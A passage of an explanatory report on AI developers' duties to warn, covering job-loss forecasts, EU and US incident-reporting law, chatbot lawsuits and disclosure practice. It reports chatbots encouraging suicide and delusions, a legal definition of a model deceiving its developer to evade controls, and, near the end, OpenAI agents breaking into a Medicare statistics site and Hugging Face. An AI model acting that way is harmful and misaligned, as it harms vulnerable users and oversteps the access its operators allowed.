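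Critics can also object that companies use warnings to pass the problem to governments. Most of Anthropic's framework is about public policy. At about 5% unemployment, it recommends measures such as wage insurance and investment accounts for all working-age adults. At about 10%, it recommends longer unemployment benefits and would support rules that slow job losses across all firms, since Anthropic argues that a firm that slows down alone loses its market to firms that do not. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it would consider a universal basic income. Anthropic also says it will pay its "fair share", and it wants the law to require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their systems and how this affects workers.

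The argument about competitors reasonably excuses a company from slowing down alone, but not from cheaper steps such as publishing usage data or helping customers retrain their staff, both of which Anthropic says it is doing. A 10% unemployment threshold also seems late. In a US labour force of about 170 million, a rise from 4.2% to 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work before the rules took effect.

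### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI has faced the opposite accusation, that it plays down the harm. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research that made AI look bad. According to eWeek's summary, economist Tom Cunningham left in September, telling colleagues in a farewell message that the research team was torn between serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member also left. Anonymous sources said the company preferred positive findings, such as an estimate that AI saves its users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI's chief economist reported to its head of global affairs, a former political adviser with a reputation for damage control.

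OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said it had expanded its economics work, which covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that people expect a company that releases AI to "take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that OpenAI should solve problems as well as describe them. But if a company waits for a solution before publishing a bad finding, it will warn the public late, and it may never warn them about job losses.

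The eWeek and Gizmodo accounts do not identify any particular study that OpenAI suppressed, but the complaint wasn't new. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

OpenAI has published a good deal since then, including an estimate that 18% of jobs face relatively high risk, but it still tends to present its results favourably. Its *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) reports that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concern tasks from another occupation, as when a salesperson explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst. OpenAI describes this as workers going beyond their traditional roles, but it could equally mean less work for analysts.

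In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited outside economists to study its usage data, offering each project $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant. The researchers control the design and analysis, but they must coordinate publication through an agreed OpenAI review path, which covers privacy, accuracy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The privacy check protects users, but "appropriate context" is vague enough to let OpenAI delay or soften a bad result. A stricter contract could limit the review to privacy and factual errors, and let researchers publish after 30 days whether or not OpenAI likes the result.

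Researchers who use public data don't need anyone's permission to publish what they find. In October OpenAI released figures on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries (*ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026), but it still chose what to include. Anthropic's economists also work for the company they study. For their scenarios, they named 18 outside economists, including Cunningham, who had commented on a draft, and they listed criticisms they had not yet resolved.

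### What a checkable warning would contain

A company could answer much of this criticism by issuing warnings that people can check. Such a warning needs a stated quantity, a date, supporting data, and a commitment to publish the result even if the forecast is wrong.

"Half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" is a poor quantity to forecast. Economists could disagree about which jobs are entry-level, and about whether to compare the future total with today's or with what it would have been without AI. The national unemployment rate is clearer, but it may change little when job losses are concentrated in one group. If unemployment doubled from 3% to 6% among the most exposed quarter of workers, the national rate would rise by only 0.75 points, from 4% to 4.75%. That would be a severe recession for office workers, but the country would still be in the lowest tier of Anthropic's framework,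 since the next tier begins at about 10%. A forecast should therefore name the group it concerns and cover hiring, where the effects may show up first.

The company should also attach a probability to the quantity, because "could" is compatible with almost any outcome. Forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 30% chance of 10% unemployment scores 0.09 if it never happens and 0.49 if it does. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so a company should publish several smaller forecasts a year and report its average score. Forecasts about the near future are especially useful, because a government that waits until 2030 to learn whether Amodei was right will have no time left to prepare.

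The company should also commit to its method in advance. Brookings, a US research organisation, warns that results can change with the measure of AI exposure, and that exposed occupations may differ from others in ways such as pandemic over-hiring or suitability for remote work. A company that chose its measure afterwards could probably find one that gave the result it wanted. It should also state what it assumes about government policy. A forecast of job losses can turn out wrong because the warning led to a programme that kept people in work.

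McCrory's forecast comes closer to this standard than Amodei's because it has a one-year deadline, but "noticeably" leaves room for argument and "because of AI" leaves more. The March study has a defined outcome and a known margin of error, and Anthropic plans to repeat it "periodically", which would be a firmer promise with a date. A better warning might read:

> We think there is a 40% chance that, by the end of 2028, unemployment among the quarter of US workers most exposed to AI will have risen at least two percentage points more since 2022 than among unexposed workers. This assumes no major new employment programme. Our exposure scores and code are public, and we will take the unemployment figures from the government's monthly household survey. We will publish the result by March 2029, whatever it is.

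Developers can forecast some other society-wide effects in the same form. For example, workers' share of national income, which governments already publish, falls in all three of Anthropic's scenarios. Amodei also told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people having economic leverage, and that he worried about what would happen if they lost it. No official statistic directly measures that leverage. A developer with such a worry can still announce it, but should say that it is a judgement and describe what evidence would change its mind.

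## What the law requires

AI developers' legal duties concern injuries, security failures and breaches of people's rights, while forecasting job losses is voluntary. Most of these duties require a developer to report to an authority, and few laws require it to warn the people at risk. In the US, much of the pressure to warn them comes from lawsuits by injured users and their families.

### The EU's AI Act

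The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring or education (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I). An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The data must let the developer judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight (European Commission, *Article 72*, consolidated text as of July 2026). A developer could satisfy this without studying wider effects, such as whether people come to depend on the system.

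Article 73 requires the developer to report "serious incidents" to the authorities. The definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidance, includes malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

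The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or involved a "widespread infringement" of people's rights. Developers can send an incomplete report first. They must report an incident even if there is only a reasonable likelihood that their system caused it.

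The developer must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This shouldn't delay an urgent repair by much, since the developer only has to notify them.

Article 73 does not require the developer to tell users or the public. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and under the EU's general market surveillance rules it can order a company to alert the people at risk.

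Article 20 applies when a developer has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements, even if nobody has been harmed. As the European Commission's *Article 20* summarises it, the developer must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system and inform distributors and deployers. A hospital would therefore learn of a fault in its diagnostic software, but the developer would not have to tell the patients.

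Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those behind most of the best-known chatbots. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, this duty began on 2 August 2025.

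The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that signs it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

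### Cybersecurity

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as phone apps, and the cloud services those products need to work. It generally doesn't cover services that people use only through a website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. This duty also applies to products that were on the market before that date.

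A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and a final report on an incident within a month of the fuller notice. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and how they can protect themselves. If it fails to do so in time, the authorities can tell them instead. This duty, like the one in the ACM's code of ethics, covers only security, so it does not apply if a chatbot encourages users' delusions.

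The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, imposes a broader duty to warn consumers about dangerous products, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers standalone software.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" developers, defined as those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that built an equally capable model with less computing power would not be covered. Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

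The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that specified kinds of event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Finally, it includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. People cannot get reports of these incidents under the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year.

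New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it, and signed the changes in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes brought the act much closer to California's, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

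An incident report in New York must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" describing it, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. It must also cover whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel, but they cannot sue under the act, which the state enforces.

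Another California law, SB 243, does require warnings to users. Since January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots have had to disclose that the chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, the companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

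| Rule | Applies from | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must users or the public be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers of high-risk systems | Reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements | Immediately | Distributors and deployers, and authorities if there is a risk | Deployers only |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Disputed (see below) | Developers of high-risk systems | None, because monitoring is continuous | Throughout the system's lifetime | None | No |
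| AI Act, Article 73 | Disputed (see below) | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| Code of practice | August 2025, voluntary | Developers that sign | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Same as Article 55 | No |
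| Cyber Resilience Act | September 2026 | Manufacturers of digital products | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National cybersecurity team and ENISA | Affected users |
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | No |
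| SB 243, California | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Running the service | Continuous, with yearly reports from July 2027 | Users, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Users |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | No |

These rules leave large gaps. Suppose a teenager kills himself after a general-purpose chatbot encouraged him to. If the death was in Europe and the developer signed the EU's code, the developer has 10 days to tell the AI Office. SB 53 would not require a report of the same death in California, because a single death counts only in a few unusual circumstances, such as loss of control of the model. None of these rules requires the developer to tell other parents what happened.

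Once Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to hiring tools, a developer whose tool unlawfully passes over women would have 15 days to report the breach of fundamental rights to the authorities, but wouldn't have to tell the women. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would require the developer to report it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products listed in Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the original dates as August 2026 and August 2027.

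According to the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules were delayed because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time. The Commission had wanted the rules to start only once it had confirmed that standards were ready. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on fixed dates.

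It is less clear whether the duties to monitor systems (Article 72) and report incidents (Article 73) were also delayed. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 20. Articles 72 and 73 are in the ninth chapter, and the Omnibus did not change that chapter's starting date. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* therefore still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the reporting duty took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* likewise treats both articles as having applied since then to AI in most Annex I products. If that is right, makers of AI-based medical devices already have these duties.

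Articles 72 and 73 probably do not yet bind the developers of high-risk systems now on the market. Under the final text's new Article 111(2), in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the whole regulation applies to a high-risk system released before the new dates "only if" its design changes significantly after those dates. Every system now on the market was released before then.

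Other parts of the text support this. The delayed provisions include the article that determines which systems are high-risk and the requirements that developers must check their systems against under Article 72. For AI in machinery, which the Omnibus moved to a separate law, legislators wanted equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 by August 2028, to match the start of "the relevant high-risk AI system rules". They apparently expected monitoring and reporting to start at the same time as the other high-risk rules.

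The main counterargument is that legislators could have added Articles 72 and 73 to the list of delayed provisions and did not, although the Commission's November 2025 proposal had also left them off. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, but the most likely answer is that the two duties have formally started and bind almost nobody before December 2027. A developer that learns of a death would still be wise to report it, because an unnecessary report would have much milder consequences than failing to make a required one.

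Under Article 111(2), a hiring tool released in November 2027 could stay outside the monitoring and reporting rules indefinitely if nobody significantly changes its design. According to the preamble, the relevant date is when the first unit was released, so the company could keep selling the same tool to new customers. The tool's performance could still drift unnoticed. The rule also gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid redesigning them afterwards. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

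The Omnibus made monitoring plans more flexible. Instead of imposing a standard template, the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules start. Developers may have less time than that, because the Commission has missed such deadlines before. Its guidance on reporting incidents was due in August 2025, but it published only a draft that September (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). The final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum described the new timeline in summer 2026.

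If the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office now supervises the system, with some exceptions, and receives its incident reports. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this move towards centralised supervision among the main changes. The AI Office can also fine these companies for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. This includes the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73, which are not on the Act's list of provisions that carry its standard fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

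### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Injured people in the EU can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, which is separate from the reporting rules. A new version covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Lawyers long argued about whether software counted as a product under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive. The new directive counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it through the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If another company builds such software into a commercial product, that company is responsible for the software's defects.

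The directive also extends responsibility past the date of sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still under its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. The developer of a hosted chatbot could therefore be liable for a harmful update like OpenAI's in April 2025, or for failing to fix a danger that emerged after release.

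Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. Under the new directive, the relevant time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. Suppose researchers show in 2029 that a certain conversational style worsens psychosis, and a chatbot released in 2027 still uses it. The developer could not excuse injuries in 2030 by saying that nobody knew of the danger in 2027.

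The rules also make it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex. Avoiding looking for harm therefore becomes riskier for a developer, because having no study of the harm protects it less than before. In the earlier example, not checking saved money unless victims had at least a 30% chance of proving their case. The new rules would increase victims' chance of doing so.

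The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination, unemployment or loneliness that falls short of an illness. According to its preamble, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, so companies have little reason to rely on warnings alone.

### Failure-to-warn lawsuits against AI companies

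In the US, someone who sues for failure to warn must generally show that the company knew or should have known of a danger, that it didn't warn adequately, and that this failure caused the harm. The claim can be about the warnings that came with the product or, in states that recognise it, the duty to warn after sale in section 10 of the Restatement.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent case against a chatbot company. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court that October. She alleged that the company knew the app was dangerous for children and failed to warn families.

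In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, as did several other families who had sued, so no jury decided whether the company should have warned anyone.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his suicide (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that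 he broke the terms of use.

If the parents can prove the 377 flags, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have known this user was in danger. Flags on one account might justify alerting his parents, but a public warning would require knowledge that the product itself is dangerous to many people. To show that OpenAI should have warned the public, a plaintiff would need evidence about many users, such as the prevalence estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025.

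### The social media verdicts and Meta's research

Two juries ruled against social media companies in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman known in court as K.G.M. said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had damaged her mental health. The jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent and had failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the total. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In New Mexico, the case concerned children's safety on Meta's platforms. The jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million.

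A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and a judge can reduce or overturn it. But these verdicts show that jurors can be persuaded to hold a technology company responsible for gradual psychological harm, and how plaintiffs can use a company's own research.

Some of Meta's internal research had been public since 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked thousands of documents. One slide from 2019 read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such issues, and that on most other problems, more of the teenagers surveyed thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. The research relied on teenagers' own accounts, so it was weak evidence that Instagram caused harm. It was much stronger evidence that Meta had been told of a possible danger. A failure-to-warn claim needs evidence both that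 the product caused harm and that the company knew of the danger.

Jurors in Los Angeles also heard about Project MYST, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. It found that parental supervision had little connection with whether teenagers could control their use of social media. The finding is awkward for a company that offers parental controls as a safeguard. Parents who knew of it might have kept their children off the app.

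In a separate case, US school districts cite the Facebook study that Meta stopped in 2020, known internally as Project Mercury. According to their court filings, one employee worried that keeping bad results quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies. Meta disputes these allegations.

A gap between what a company finds and what it tells the public often hurts the company's defense in court, so disclosing findings is a better response to the legal risk than doing less research. A company that publishes a worrying finding, along with its limitations, still has to deal with the danger, but a plaintiff can no longer accuse it of hiding that finding.

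Florida sued OpenAI in 2026, and as in the New Mexico case, the plaintiff is a state. Under consumer protection law, a state can generally seek penalties and court orders without proving that a product caused a particular person's death. Families often find causation the hardest thing to prove, so state suits are a bigger threat to developers than one would expect from their number. Florida's accusations, like the Raines', are unproven.

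### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and US courts have traditionally treated ideas differently from objects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms, and they sued the book's publisher. A federal appeals court ruled against them because the information in a book is not a product. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated differently.

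Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction works for age checks but is harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters its users, because the flattery is both a design flaw and the content of its messages. A plaintiff would probably do better to challenge the training that made the chatbot flatter people than any one reply.

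Plaintiffs can avoid the question of whether a chatbot is a product by suing for negligence, which requires proof that the company was careless.

### Proving the cause

Even a plaintiff who can prove that a company knew of a danger must connect it to their own injury. Statistics alone rarely do this. Take the earlier example in which a chatbot raises the rate of mental health crises from 1 in 1,000 users a month to 1.2 in 1,000. Of every 12 users who have a crisis, 10 would have had one anyway. The probability that the chatbot caused a given crisis is therefore

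(1.2 − 1) / 1.2 ≈ 17%

Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50%. A victim relying only on statistics would have to show that the chatbot more than doubled the rate of crises. A chatbot could therefore cause 200 crises a month among a million users without any victim being able to win on statistics alone.

Chat logs can raise the probability that a chatbot caused the harm in an individual case. If a user had no history of delusions, and the transcript shows the chatbot introducing one and reinforcing it for weeks, the average probability across all users is much less relevant. California juries commonly ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so it need not be the only cause. Causation is particularly difficult to establish in suicide cases, because many courts have traditionally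 treated suicide as the person's own act, so the defendant is not considered its legal cause unless an exception applies.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must also show that a warning would have changed what happened, unless the court presumes that it would have. The most convincing witness may be a parent who says they would have taken away their child's phone, since a person in crisis might well have ignored the warning.

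### Free speech and compelled warnings

The First Amendment limits US legislators' power to make AI companies publish warnings. The leading test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Governments can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court struck down notices that California required of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, but said it did not question health and safety warnings "long considered permissible".

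Courts may block a required warning if scientists disagree about the danger. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that California could not make companies warn that the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. One international agency had classed it as a probable cause, but most regulators had found no such risk. In November 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a Colorado law requiring social media companies to show young users notices about how social media affects their health.

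A compulsory notice that "this chatbot causes loneliness" would probably fail in court, since the best trial so far did not establish whether heavy use makes people lonely. A notice that the chatbot is not human and can give wrong answers would be much easier to defend. Legislators could also require companies to publish measurements, such as how many users show signs of dependence. But in 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the requirement forced them to take positions on controversial questions. A requirement to count deaths or hospital admissions would be safer than one to count "harmful" conversations.

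Companies also use free speech as a defence against lawsuits. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive its chatbots' output. Judge Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. If higher courts decide that it is, plaintiffs will find it harder to win damages over a chatbot's output. Claims about missing warnings would probably be affected less, because a company can warn people about its chatbot without removing any of the output.

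## Whom to tell, in what order, and what to say

Laws that require a developer to report a danger usually name an authority that must be told. The developer mostly has to decide for itself who else to tell, whom to tell first and how much detail to give.

Suppose an AI tool that writes up hospital appointments sometimes leaves out a patient's allergies. The hospitals, which are the deployers, can switch it off, and doctors can reread their notes. Patients whose notes are already wrong can have them corrected before someone prescribes the wrong drug. A regulator can check whether competing tools have the same fault, but the general public can do very little.

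The developer should normally first tell whoever can prevent the most harm soonest, which here means the hospitals. It probably doesn't know which patients are at risk, but the hospitals can find out, so it should ask them to contact those patients. It can tell the regulator on the same day. It should make others wait only if the news itself would do damage.

### When secrecy protects people

The best reason to tell an authority first and the public later is that attackers read warnings too. Suppose a flaw lets attackers steal patient records through an AI assistant used at 1,000 hospitals, and a repair will take four weeks. If the developer publishes the flaw now, 400 hospitals will switch the assistant off and attackers will get into the other 600. If the developer stays silent until the repair is ready, attackers will get into all 1,000 if they find the flaw themselves, and none if they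 don't. Silence therefore leads to fewer break-ins on average as long as the chance that attackers find the flaw in those four weeks is below 60%.

If only the developer's own staff have seen the flaw, the chance that attackers will exploit it even without a public warning (q) might be 5%, and silence is clearly right. If attackers are already using it, q is 100%, and silence leaves exposed the 400 hospitals that would have protected themselves. Publishing becomes the better choice when q exceeds the share of people who couldn't act on a warning, so a developer that gives people something effective to do can publish sooner.

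Secrecy also becomes riskier the longer it lasts. A 5% risk every four weeks adds up to about 49% over a year. A private message to the hospitals would be better than either option if it stayed private, but a message sent to 1,000 organisations would probably leak within four weeks.

The security reasons for delaying a warning don't apply to a chatbot that encourages delusions. There is no attacker who would exploit the information, and the chatbot harms the same people whether or not the developer discloses the problem. A developer that delays a warning for security reasons should be able to explain who would misuse the information, and how.

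### Coordinated disclosure in software security

Security researchers use a routine called coordinated disclosure for flaws that attackers could exploit. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the two publish the details once users can install a fix. The finder usually sets a deadline, because otherwise the maker could ignore the report. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If the fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

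In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has done so. It names the maker, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details, so users know that a repair is coming without attackers learning much about the flaw.

The routine works less well if a repair is slow or partial. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel about serious flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, in its processor chips. The companies involved planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and the news came out six days early. Intel had not told the US government's cybersecurity team beforehand, so officials learned of the flaws when the public did.

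Some AI dangers cannot be fixed. If a researcher finds an easy way to strip the safety training from an open-weight model, publishing the method would help people misuse existing copies for years. The developer can still tell the companies that host the model, and announce that the weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it.

Other dangers are too widespread to be handled by a private report to any one maker. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August 2026 open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. A public letter made sense because there was no single flaw to keep secret, and hospitals and water treatment plants needed to hear about the danger to prepare for it.

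### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses will take years to repair. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes the government notices that came before the statement.

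| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | The two companies separately find the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and report them to the US government. They have not published the exact dates. |
| 2 December 2026 | Three US federal bodies announce that American companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and see no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, separately describes a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. |
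| 5 December 2026 | The companies publish their joint statement. |
| First half of 2027 | Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption, several years earlier than they had intended. |

The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm or reveal their methods, and they restricted access to the findings. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks. They also wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

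There is a good case for this order. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a quick update can't fix them, and organisations have to replace the encryption system by system. An attacker who had the method during that time could do a lot of damage. Moving to the post-quantum standards is the main protective step whichever algorithm is weak, so the companies could tell people what to do without telling attackers which algorithm it is.

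The secrecy still has drawbacks. An organisation with hundreds of systems can't tell which to replace first. The Rupture Brief points out that Bitcoin uses a type of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove that an owner authorised a payment, and that the companies did not disclose whether the flaws affect it. Even the announcement helps attackers a little, because they learn from it that there are flaws to find and that an AI model can find them. The companies acknowledged that laboratories outside America are also doing research, so the chance that someone else finds the flaws will grow. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method, which makes slow replacement riskier than it looks.

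Outsiders can't check the claim either. In July, by contrast, Anthropic published details of two attacks on cryptographic algorithms. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use at the time, so publication endangered nobody. One of them broke weakened versions of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in a few hours. A blog post on cryptography, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that such an attack is extremely easy to verify, because its discoverers can release code for anyone to run. The post adds that subtler attacks are harder to check, even with a computer-verified proof, because experts must still confirm that it proves the right thing. The December statement gave the public neither code nor proof. The companies could reduce this problem by letting a few independent cryptographers examine the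 findings in confidence and publish their verdict.

Telling only one government first is also debatable. People in every country use the same encryption, and the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could have an interest in keeping a weakness secret. The companies' support for a faster switch to the new standards makes this less of a worry here, but a developer in their position should still ask its government when it will brief allies.

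The weakest part of the disclosure was its coordination. According to The Rupture Brief, Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two US notices of 2 December, although they were not strictly contradictory, since a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The companies' explanation came three days after the notices. If they and the agencies had published one agreed text on 2 December, with an estimate of how long people had to act, people would have had less reason to panic. The joint statement also gives no date for a further update.

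### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. In the table, dates up to 24 September are in Australian time. The prime minister dates the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the US.

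| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, gets into the Medicare statistics portal. |
| July | OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI starts to review its agents' earlier activity. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the Medicare breach. |
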